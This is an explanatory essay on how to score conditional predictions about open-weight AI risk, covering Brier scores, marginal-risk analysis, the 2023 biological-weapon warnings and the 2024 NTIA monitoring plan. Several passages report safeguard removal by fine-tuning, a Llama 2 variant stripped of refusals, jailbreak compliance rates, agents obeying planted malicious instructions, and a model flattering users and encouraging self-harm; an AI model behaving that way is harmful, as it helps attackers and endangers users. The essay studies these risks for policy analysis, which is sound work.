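# Predictions about open-weight AI that depend on a future capability threshold, and how to score them

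## What a threshold prediction says and why it can go unscored

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. A closed model is either available only through its developer's service or not released at all. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is wrong for most of them, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the training pipeline.

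Since 2023, people have argued over whether developers should stay free to release weights as models grow more capable. Much of the argument consists of conditional predictions. Some people warn of what will happen if open-weight models pass a certain level of capability, while their opponents warn of what will happen if governments restrict them. It can take years for the condition to be met, and sometimes it is worded so loosely that nobody could tell whether it had been.

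### What changes when the weights are out

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the weights, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could keep sharing them.

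Users can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, and anyone running the model on their own machine can leave these off. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, can undo that. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they expect technical defences to make harmful fine-tuning laborious at best.

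Releasing a model's weights also removes monitoring. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut people off. Tse and colleagues note that once the weights are public, the developer cannot see who is using the model or trace a particular misuse to its source. But many users have neither the skill nor the motive to strip out safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes, and the largest models need so much computing power that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

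### The two sides

The restriction side would limit the release of weights above some level of capability, or set conditions on it. They need not want a ban. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the company had never advocated one. He asked for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" before release. His main example is biology. A capable enough model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. If the model were open-weight, its developer could not recall it after release.

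Supporters of open weights think developers should be free to release them unless someone shows harm. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Microsoft that many other technology companies signed, makes this case. It argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that they put competitive pressure on the leading developers. It also argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', that closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

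The facts about release are hardly in dispute, since the letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But the signatories expect broad access to strengthen defence, while Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more, and he wants to decide the question by testing. Their disagreement is about models above some level of capability, so arguments about weaker models do not settle it.

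### The parts of a threshold prediction

A prediction that someone can score has five parts. The two examples below are invented, one for each side.

| Part | A warning about release | A warning about restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An open-weight model reaches the threshold | A government requires a licence to release weights above the threshold |
| Threshold | Level X on a named test | A stated amount of training compute |
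| Outcome | Someone uses the model in an attack with at least a stated amount of damage | The number of companies offering advanced models falls by half |
| Comparison | What the attacker could have done with closed models and existing tools | What happens in a similar country without the licence |
| Deadline | Within a year of the release | Within three years of the law |

The threshold and the condition are easy to confuse. The threshold is a level, such as a test score or an amount of training compute, while the condition is the "if" part of the prediction, an event that has to happen before the rest applies. A closed model may pass level X long before any open-weight model does, and until one does, the condition in a warning about open weights is unmet.

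A threshold prediction usually needs two deadlines, one for the condition to be met and one for the outcome to follow after that. A resolution rule sets out in writing, beforehand, both deadlines, the measure, and the person or body who decides whether the prediction came true.

Most of the predictions that people actually make about open weights lack one or more of these parts.

### How a prediction escapes a score

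Sometimes the condition never arrives. Microsoft's letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". If no government adopts such restrictions, nobody finds out whether they would have had those effects. This is a called-off prediction, and it earns neither credit nor blame. (The word "premature" does some extra work here. A restriction that turned out harmless could always count as one that was not premature.)

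The most common fault is an undefined threshold. Amodei's "sufficiently capable" has no number attached, so two honest readers could disagree about whether a given release met it. As late as November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated". Even professional writers of resolution rules make this mistake. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a contract on which model would be the "top AI model" of the month. The rule set the time of the decision, 10 a.m. on 30 April 2026, but didn't name the leaderboard or test that would determine the top model.

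A prediction without a deadline can go unscored indefinitely. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models "could soon cross critical capability thresholds", but "soon" sets no date after which the prediction would be false. Their reasons nearly supply one. Developers of closed models had reported that they were nearing critical thresholds, and estimates put the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level that a closed model has reached, at six to twelve months. A forecaster could combine these to set a deadline of one year after the first closed model crosses a threshold.

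The baseline for judging how much a model added can shift after the event. Suppose a gang runs a large fraud with a modified open-weight model. The model has added a great deal compared with the tools of 2022, but it may have added very little compared with a closed model that the gang could have tricked into helping. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a similar argument about fine-tuning, citing an attack that worked both on Llama 2, an open-weight model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune. The argument is fair, but it helps with scoring only if the forecaster chose the baseline beforehand, and a baseline of whatever other models are available changes with every release.

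Finally, the outcome may be impossible to observe. An attacker who runs a modified model on private hardware leaves no record with the developer. Investigators may recover the malicious code without ever learning which model wrote it, or whether a model did. A prediction that open weights will contribute to a serious attack could therefore come true without anyone being able to confirm it. Advocates of open weights have the same problem when they predict that a restriction will keep companies from being founded, because nobody can observe the companies that would have existed without it.

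### Marginal risk

Researchers have examined the comparison more carefully than the other four parts. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that a study of misuse should estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Their six-step framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security.

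1. Identify the threat. Say what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, because a lone hacker and a state have different means.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals sent targeted fraudulent emails long before language models could write them.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, that is, of what open models add once steps 2 and 3 are on the table.
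5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition, with new defences or changes to old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, on subjects ranging from disinformation and voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these six did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not make the studies wrong. One study on biological weapons, for example, had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet.

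So the evidence of early 2024 could not settle the matter, and incomplete studies of a danger do not prove safety. Applying the framework does not always give a reassuring result, either. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and there were already victims. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same tools.

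The judgement about software flaws came with a list of its assumptions, as step 6 requires. One was that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, which is what a threshold prediction denies. Someone can accept the whole 2024 assessment and still believe that a later model will be different, and the framework can't be used to test that belief until there is a later model to assess. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the risk would change along with capabilities and defences. They also said that the framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or cover dangers that no one has yet thought of.

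### Scoring a forecast with an "if" in it

The standard treatment of conditional forecasts goes back to Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who worked on the foundations of probability. In a 1936 paper, he proposed that a statement of the form "if A, then C" is true if A and C both happen, false if A happens and C does not, and null if A does not happen. *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2019) quotes and discusses this proposal.

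The idea behind this is a bet. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of an attack within a year if an open-weight model reaches level X should be willing to pay 20 cents for a ticket tied to that prediction. If a model reaches X, the ticket pays a dollar if an attack follows within a year and nothing otherwise. If no model reaches X, the bet is off and the buyer gets the 20 cents back. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) gives these terms in general form.

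A bet needs someone to take the other side, but one can grade a forecaster alone with the score that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier worried that a bad grading system would tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. The score is now usually written as (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1, for a forecaster who was certain and wrong. Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures below.

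The score removes the temptation because forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true probability of the event is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p.

Now take two forecasters. One gives 20% for an attack within a year of an open-weight model reaching level X. The other gives 1%.

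| What happens | Score of the 20% forecaster | Score of the 1% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches X, no attack within the year | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| A model reaches X, an attack within the year | 0.64 | 0.9801 |
| No model reaches X | none | none |

After a year without an attack, the 1% forecaster is ahead by about 0.04. The lead should be small, since the other forecaster also thought an attack was unlikely. An attack would put the 1% forecaster behind by 0.34, more than eight times as much. On average, the 1% forecast scores better if the true probability is below 10.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and worse if it is above.

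One round is therefore weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Brier meant his score for long runs. In his illustration, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecasts averaged 0.19 on his scale, against 0.42 for someone who had said 30% every time, and the gap measures the forecaster's skill at telling the occasions apart. But the first crossing of a given threshold by an open-weight model happens only once. The score alone also does not determine how much a quiet year afterwards should change anyone's mind, which is a question about evidence from non-events.

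Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains a format in which users of the forecasting site give two probabilities for an event, one if some earlier event happens and one if it does not. The site scores only the forecast whose condition came about. For open weights, such a pair would show how much danger a forecaster attaches to the threshold. It would not isolate marginal risk, because closed models will probably be well past level X by the year an open-weight model reaches it, and the difference between the two probabilities would reflect both.

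In the third row of the table, neither forecaster gets a score. This conflicts with textbook logic, which counts "if A, then C" as true unless A is true and C is false. Dorothy Edgington discusses the consequences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001). Someone says, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", and you don't touch it. By the textbook rule the remark was true, whether or not the wire was live.

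Under this rule, if no open-weight model reaches level X, then "if a model reaches X, an attack will follow" and "if a model reaches X, no attack will follow" both come out true, so both sides could claim success. Even before the year is over, anyone who doubts that a model will reach X would have to regard every prediction about what happens next as probably true. De Finetti's rule avoids both problems, and it seems to be close to how people think. Égré and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants judged conditional sentences "true", "false" or "neither", and their answers fitted his table better than the rival ones.

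A prediction that is called off can still have had content. If someone predicts that touching a wire will give a shock and nobody touches it, the wire was still either live or dead, and a tester could have shown which. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is an uplift study, which measures how much the model improves a person's performance on a harmful task over the tools they already have. Such a study can provide evidence about a prediction before anyone has attempted an attack, but it scores a different claim, about capability.

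Another difficulty arises when the forecast influences the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise. Governments respond with social distancing, cases stay low, and the forecast turns out wrong because people believed it. It helps to make the forecast conditional on the response. The forecaster then predicts many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions can be correct. But this is only guaranteed to work if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition. A warning about open weights might persuade a developer to keep a model closed, which changes the condition. It might also persuade companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders more strictly, which would lower the chance of an attack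 even if the model is released.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that when forecasts have this kind of influence, the usual scoring rules can fail to reward honesty even for conditional forecasts. For example, a forecaster who believes 20% but announces 90% may frighten a developer into holding the weights back, and then nobody will ever score the 90%.

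## The 2023 warnings about pandemic agents and the next generation of models

In 2023, the best-known open-weight model was Llama 2, which Meta released in July. Most people who wanted limits on release worried that its successors could help someone start a pandemic, and did not claim that Llama 2 itself could. A testimony to the US Senate, a policy paper and a small experiment set out this worry in the second half of that year, but only the testimony included a date for when the danger might arrive.

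### The testimony

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI models could supply the specialist knowledge needed for some steps in using biology to cause harm, knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". But Amodei thought that "a straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested "a substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", giving many more people the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

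Amodei said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these multiply to roughly 6- to 20-fold a year, or 30- to 8,000-fold over two to three years. This is a forecast of what goes into a model. To predict what the model could do for an attacker, Amodei relied on the biology study, which he described only "at a very coarse level of detail", offering senators private briefings on the rest.

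The forecast was about AI systems in general. Open-weight models came up as one of three ways a bad actor might get a dangerous system, along with stealing one or building one from scratch. The condition about guardrails is less firm than it looks, because the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes Amodei giving the same forecast at the hearing without that condition.

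### The policy paper

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, dealt directly with open weights. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, but argued that this might soon stop being true of some "highly capable" models, meaning those that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better.

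Their argument has three steps. First, such models might give people dangerous abilities, for example in making biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. Second, releasing the weights would help attackers more than defenders, because attackers can strip out safeguards and add new abilities, while flaws in a model are slow to find and hard to fix in every copy. Third, developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving outside researchers special access.

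By "extreme risks" they meant significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. For scale, a footnote cites earlier work that referred to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wrote that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet "surpass a critical threshold of capability" to pose such risks. But they advised, in a passage critics would later pick up, that it was "prudent to assume" the next generation of models could be capable enough to bring about some of them, so developers and policymakers should prepare at once. On timing, they quoted Anthropic's view that the effects were "likely small today" but could materialise in two to three years.

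The paper recommends that developers assess the risks before release, including what others could do by modifying the model, and withhold the weights if the risks outweigh the benefits. It recommends that governments enforce this where the stakes are high enough. It does not call for a ban on open models, and a model that is too risky at first might become safe to release once defences improve. In a footnote in the recommendations, more than twenty pages after the advice about the next generation, the authors say they "do not make any predictions about how risky the next generation" will be.

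### The experiment

About a month later, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported a test with real users in *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access*. The team, from MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recruited 17 people around Boston. Some knew nothing about biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, though not in virology. Each played a bioterrorist who openly sought to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because it would probably fail to spread today, given people's immunity to related strains. The participants could search the web and question two versions of Llama 2 side by side, one with Meta's safeguards and one with the safeguards removed by further training.

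Users had to be frank about their intentions because even weak safeguards tend to catch someone who announces a plan for mass murder, though users could otherwise easily talk their way around the safeguards of 2023. Meta's version would therefore treat these users roughly as a future model with excellent safeguards would treat anyone with bad intentions, and the comparison would show how much protection such safeguards give once the weights are public.

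Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely. Meta's version almost always refused their requests, while the modified version nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics. All but one participant found the modified version much more useful. In the one to three hours available, nobody learned enough to obtain the virus, as measured by the researchers' checklist of the information someone would need, though one person came very close. The models also invented facts and references, which took up a lot of the participants' time.

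Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold at which free access does more harm than good. They added, "Future models will." They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to protect them, should be liable for any catastrophe above a set size and should have to insure against it.

The experiment showed that safeguards make a large difference and that anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply. It could not show how much Llama 2 helped, with or without safeguards, because no group worked with the internet alone. Every participant had both versions and a search engine at once, so nobody can tell which of them a given piece of information depended on. The researchers wrote that public sources contained enough to map out several routes to the virus. They argued that a model is still useful as a tutor, which explains and advises. That's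 plausible, but testing it would have taken a group with only a search engine.

The paper's title has also changed. The title on the preprint server refers to "future large language models", but the one on the manuscript lacks the word "future". The word looks like a late addition, which would fit the paper's history, since the team revised it within days after critics complained about the missing comparison.

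### The critique and the replies

The fullest of these complaints is *Propaganda or Science*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023). It sets two tests for anyone who wants to restrict open models because of biological weapons. The first is whether a model provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and the second is whether lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in something else, such as growing the material in quantity, then even a model that taught perfectly would remove only the remaining 0.1%.

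1a3orn then followed up every source on biological risk that Seger and colleagues had cited. The best evidence came from Anthropic, but nobody outside the company could see the data. One overview called it an open question how much better language models were than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects. Several of the other sources led back to a single classroom exercise, in which students without scientific training had asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The exercise had no internet-only group either, and its write-up did not discuss what the students could have found by searching. 1a3orn considered the experiment by Gopal and colleagues no better, and complained that the revised paper gave no evidence for its claim that the extra training on virology papers had taught the model nothing.

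The weakest part of the essay was its suggestion that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded much of this research, was getting the results it wanted. Commenters pointed out that the foundation had also paid for work arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. The essay's criticism of the evidence held up much better. A co-author of the Llama 2 experiment, speaking personally and not for the team, agreed in the thread that without an internet-only group the experiment did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk. A co-author of the policy paper called the criticism of the cited literature valid.

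Commenters then argued about whether anyone had been warning about current models. One quoted the footnote in which Seger and colleagues say they are not making a prediction. Another wrote that nobody serious thought existing models were dangerous, and that advocates of open weights kept attacking a claim their opponents had not made. A third disagreed, reporting that one of the Llama 2 paper's authors had just said the model's release had harmed everyone on Earth.

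1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but argued in *Propaganda or Science* and its thread that Seger and colleagues were inconsistent about it. If the footnote is taken literally, the paper says only that developers should not release a model when the risks outweigh the benefits, a near-tautology that 1a3orn was happy to accept. But the paper also told policymakers to act now because the next generation might be dangerous. 1a3orn's objection was that the paper's claims about the world concerned models that could be any distance in the future, while its advice concerned models that were about to arrive.

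The experiment's author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have roughly no effect on drug development or general biological research in the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons would be different. 1a3orn replied that language models might speed up laboratory work in the way that Excel does, for terrorists and everyone else alike, and that this would probably be good overall. Both expected models to become useful in biology, but they disagreed about whether general usefulness would remove whatever was stopping an attacker. Neither the 2023 experiment nor the bet could have settled this disagreement.

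Another reply was that some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. An employee of SecureBio said that biosecurity researchers had often formed their views partly from examples they could not share, such as realistic ways for a non-expert to make a dangerous virus. 1a3orn accepted that this happens, but thought that people who want laws passed based on secret evidence have to be especially careful with the reasoning they do show, and should pay trusted opponents to check it. Scorers cannot give a forecaster credit for evidence that stays private, so they can score only the public forecast and its terms.

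### The comparison that was missing

People on both sides knew that a better study was coming. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a forum post about the same dispute, mentioned that RAND, an American research institute, was already comparing teams that had only the internet with teams that also had language models.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest published RAND's results in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They gave small teams of volunteers scenarios in which to plan a biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, and others could also use one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Experts then graded how likely the plans were to work. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly better plans than teams without one. The models gave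 some worrying answers, but these mostly matched what was already on the internet.

This was the comparison 1a3orn had asked for, and the result was what 1a3orn expected. With so few teams, however, only a large effect would have stood out from the ordinary differences between teams. The models also had their safeguards on, although the teams could try to get around them, so the study did not test what someone could do with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards. It was also limited to planning on paper with 2023 models.

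According to all three warnings, the models of 2023 were not yet dangerous, so RAND's result was consistent with them. It was evidence against the view that Llama 2 was a present danger. Later researchers can also use it as a baseline, repeating the study with a newer model to see whether the difference between the teams has grown.

### The claims, part by part

The table breaks the three warnings down into the five parts of a threshold prediction.

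| Part | Amodei | Seger and colleagues | Gopal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Nobody puts suitable guardrails in place (written version only) | The next generation of models arrives | Developers release the weights of future models |
| Threshold | AI can fill in all the missing steps | "Sufficiently high" general capability | "Advanced" models |
| Outcome | Many more people could carry out a large attack | Extreme risks become possible | Knowledge of how to obtain pandemic agents spreads |
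| Comparison | Google and textbooks | Other ways of sharing the model | The same model with its safeguards |
| Deadline | July 2025 to July 2026 | None | None |

The Llama 2 paper makes the most confident claim, but no number of harmless models could prove it wrong, because "Future models will" has no deadline. The words "will trigger" and "inevitably" suggest a probability close to 100%, which would be a bold forecast if it had a date.

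Amodei's forecast is much better than the other two in this respect, but he said "substantial" instead of giving a number. If he meant 20%, his Brier score would be 0.64 if the capability arrived on time and 0.04 if it did not. If he meant 60%, the scores would be 0.16 and 0.36. The judge's interpretation of "substantial" could therefore change his score for the same event from bad to fairly good.

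### What happened by the date

On 22 May 2025, twenty-two months after the testimony, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for the first time. These safeguards tighten security against theft of the weights and add measures to stop users getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for these safeguards, but could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had done with every earlier model.

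This is weak evidence for Amodei's prediction, even though it came two months before his window opened, because a precaution reflects the developer's uncertainty and reveals very little about the model. Suppose a company switches on its safeguards whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. When it does so, outsiders learn only that its estimate is above 10%, which could mean 15% or 95%. A low trigger makes sense when a false alarm means that some biologists get unhelpful answers and a missed one could mean a pandemic, but it also means that many of the alarms should turn out to be false.

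The same caution applies to a model's behavior. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 commentary, suggests that Anthropic's worry about bioterrorism can be judged by how quickly its model Claude Fable refuses when someone raises the subject. This is a fair measure of worry, but the model would refuse just as quickly if the worry were misplaced.

The bar was also lower than the one Amodei had set. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by Seger and colleagues, places a model at this level if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with what people could do without language models. A model could meet this bar by helping with a few hard steps, whereas Amodei had spoken of all of them.

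Anthropic went further in September 2026, when its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the threshold for known, as opposed to novel, weapons. This is closer to what Amodei forecast. But the company that made the forecast also designed the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and it had committed to erring on the side of caution. There is less evidence from other sources, and the most direct test so far, a 2026 trial with novices in a real laboratory, found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. In July 2026, as the three years in his forecast ran out, Amodei still described the danger as something a capable enough model might bring.

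The milder half of the forecast came true. Within the time he gave, his own company could no longer rule out "first, nascent signs of risk", which many critics in 2023 would not have expected. The public evidence does not show whether any model could fill in all the missing pieces by July 2026, so a judge would have to leave the stronger half unresolved.

If the condition about guardrails is read strictly, the forecast does not apply to any model that had suitable guardrails, which presumably includes Claude Opus 4. It still applies to open-weight models, because users can remove their guardrails, but the deadline needs adjusting. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, a window of July 2025 to July 2026 for AI in general becomes about January 2026 to July 2027 for open-weight models, and that window is still open.

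### Which generation was next

The advice from Seger and colleagues is harder to judge, partly because assuming that the next models might be dangerous could be prudent even if they turned out harmless. The advice is therefore consistent with the footnote that disclaims any prediction. But it is only good if the probability of danger is above some level, and the paper gives neither the level nor the probability. 1a3orn was right that this leaves nothing to refute.

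Even if we treat the advice as a forecast, the word "generation" is ambiguous. When the paper came out, Anthropic's leading model was Claude 2. If the next generation was Claude 3, released in March 2024, the warning was premature, because Anthropic kept that model at the lower safety level. But a reader could also call Claude 3 an improved version of the same kind of model and say the next generation began with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when the stricter safeguards came in. On that reading, the warning looks well timed. Among open-weight models, the successor to Llama 2 was Llama 3, which came out in April 2024 and led to no known attack. Each of these readings is reasonable, so a judge who can choose among them after the event can reach whichever verdict he prefers.

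Seger and colleagues come closer to a testable forecast in another footnote, where they write that it is prudent to expect models at Anthropic's third safety level to "begin to emerge in the near future". That level has a published definition, and Anthropic announces when it applies the label. If the footnote had said "by the end of 2025" instead of "in the near future", the forecast could have been proved wrong, and a judge would only have had to decide whether a label applied as a precaution counts.

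Some people in the thread named a model. One commenter supposed for the sake of argument that the danger would become real "around GPT-5 level", and worked out what a regulator should then require. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so anyone can date when that condition was met and test GPT-5 or models that match it. The commenter admitted the number was a guess, but naming a model still makes a prediction easier to score than careful wording that doesn't identify a specific threshold.

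Forecasters may soon have to specify which tools a model can use, as well as naming the model. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the 2023 policy paper. He expects that people will soon put biological questions to AI agents that use a set of specialised biology programs and explain the results in plain language. Such an agent could be dangerous even if its language model had passed every test when tested alone.

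Supporters of open models were no more careful with their own warnings. In the same thread, a commenter thought it "quite possible" that open models more capable than GPT-4 "will be banned within the next two years", because of biological risk. The prediction has a threshold, an outcome and a deadline of November 2025, so it can be checked against the law. No such ban came, and in August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. But "quite possible" is as vague as "substantial". If it meant 20%, the commenter's penalty for being wrong is only 0.04.

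## The US plan of 2024 to monitor open models against thresholds

The warnings of 2023 left their thresholds undefined. A US government study that began in October of that year might have defined them. President Biden's executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and to recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the study, received 332 comments, and reported in July 2024.

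### Three steps and no numbers

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) weighs three policies: restricting weights, promoting openness, or monitoring the evidence and staying ready to act. NTIA chose the third because it had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would "never be appropriate in the future". Like Kapoor and colleagues, it judged open-weight models by their marginal risk. It also argued that a ban would make evidence harder to gather, since researchers would have fewer models to study.

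Developers could therefore go on releasing weights, as the open side wanted, but without any promise that this would last. NTIA proposed that the government take three steps:

1. Collect evidence. Test and audit models, including closed ones, and fund research on how people use them.
2. Evaluate the evidence. Compare indicators of each risk with thresholds set for them.
3. Act if the indicators cross the thresholds and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits. The government could license or forbid the release of weights, or leave models alone and control something else, such as laboratory materials.

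In the *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA asks the government to keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each entry would have one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. A completed entry would have been easier to score than any of the 2023 warnings.

NTIA gives both technical and social examples of indicators. The technical ones include whether a model handles images as well as text, whether AI agents can manipulate their surroundings, and how often a model makes things up or shows racial bias. The social ones include how widely people have adopted a system and how easily they can buy materials that would be dangerous when combined with it. A separate list of ten factors for deciding which models to monitor includes parameters, training compute, training data and performance on particular tasks.

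NTIA cared most about leading indicators of what open-weight models will be able to do later, mainly what closed models can already do. It called the capability lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway", because restrictions work best before a capability appears in a model that anyone can download.

Neither the steps nor the appendix gives a number for any threshold. The appendix has a worked example about models that help people make weapons. The example uses two indicators, which are how much education someone needs to make a weapon with the model's help and how hard the materials are to get. For each combination, a grid lists responses that an agency might consider. In the grid, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of certain classes, "materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers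 who fine-tune closed models.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Nothing |
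| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

This comes close to a usable threshold. An evaluator could recruit people with master's degrees and test whether they can make a harmless stand-in for the weapon with a model's help. But the grid doesn't specify how many would have to succeed. If one in fifty did, a cautious official could say that people with master's degrees can now make the weapon, and a sceptic could deny it. NTIA also warned that the template only illustrates the process and does not suggest actual thresholds, and that the agency in charge might decide against every option in a cell.

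NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and that evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. Testing closed models first would help with the second problem, but only if open models lag behind closed ones by longer than the government takes to act.

### What survived the change of president

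In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that did tie export controls to a numerical threshold. The rule controlled the export of weights from closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending its requirement that developers report on their largest models. In May, his administration announced that it would not enforce the export rule.

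The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models, partly in the hope that American ones would become a world standard. It left developers to decide whether to release their weights. It also gave NTIA a new job, helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The testing continued, however. NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing centre, to examine leading models before and after their release. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to evaluate leading models for risks to national security and study Chinese models for security flaws and political bias.

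In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The DeepSeek models performed worse than the American models in the comparison, especially on software engineering and cyber tasks. When tested with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also twelve times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI also tracked adoption and found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown about tenfold since January. It later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

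The capability comparison is roughly what NTIA wanted, because it shows how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The 94% figure is less relevant to NTIA's question. Weak safeguards add little to the risk from an open-weight model, since attackers can remove them anyway. They matter more to a business that builds a product on DeepSeek and expects it to refuse dangerous requests.

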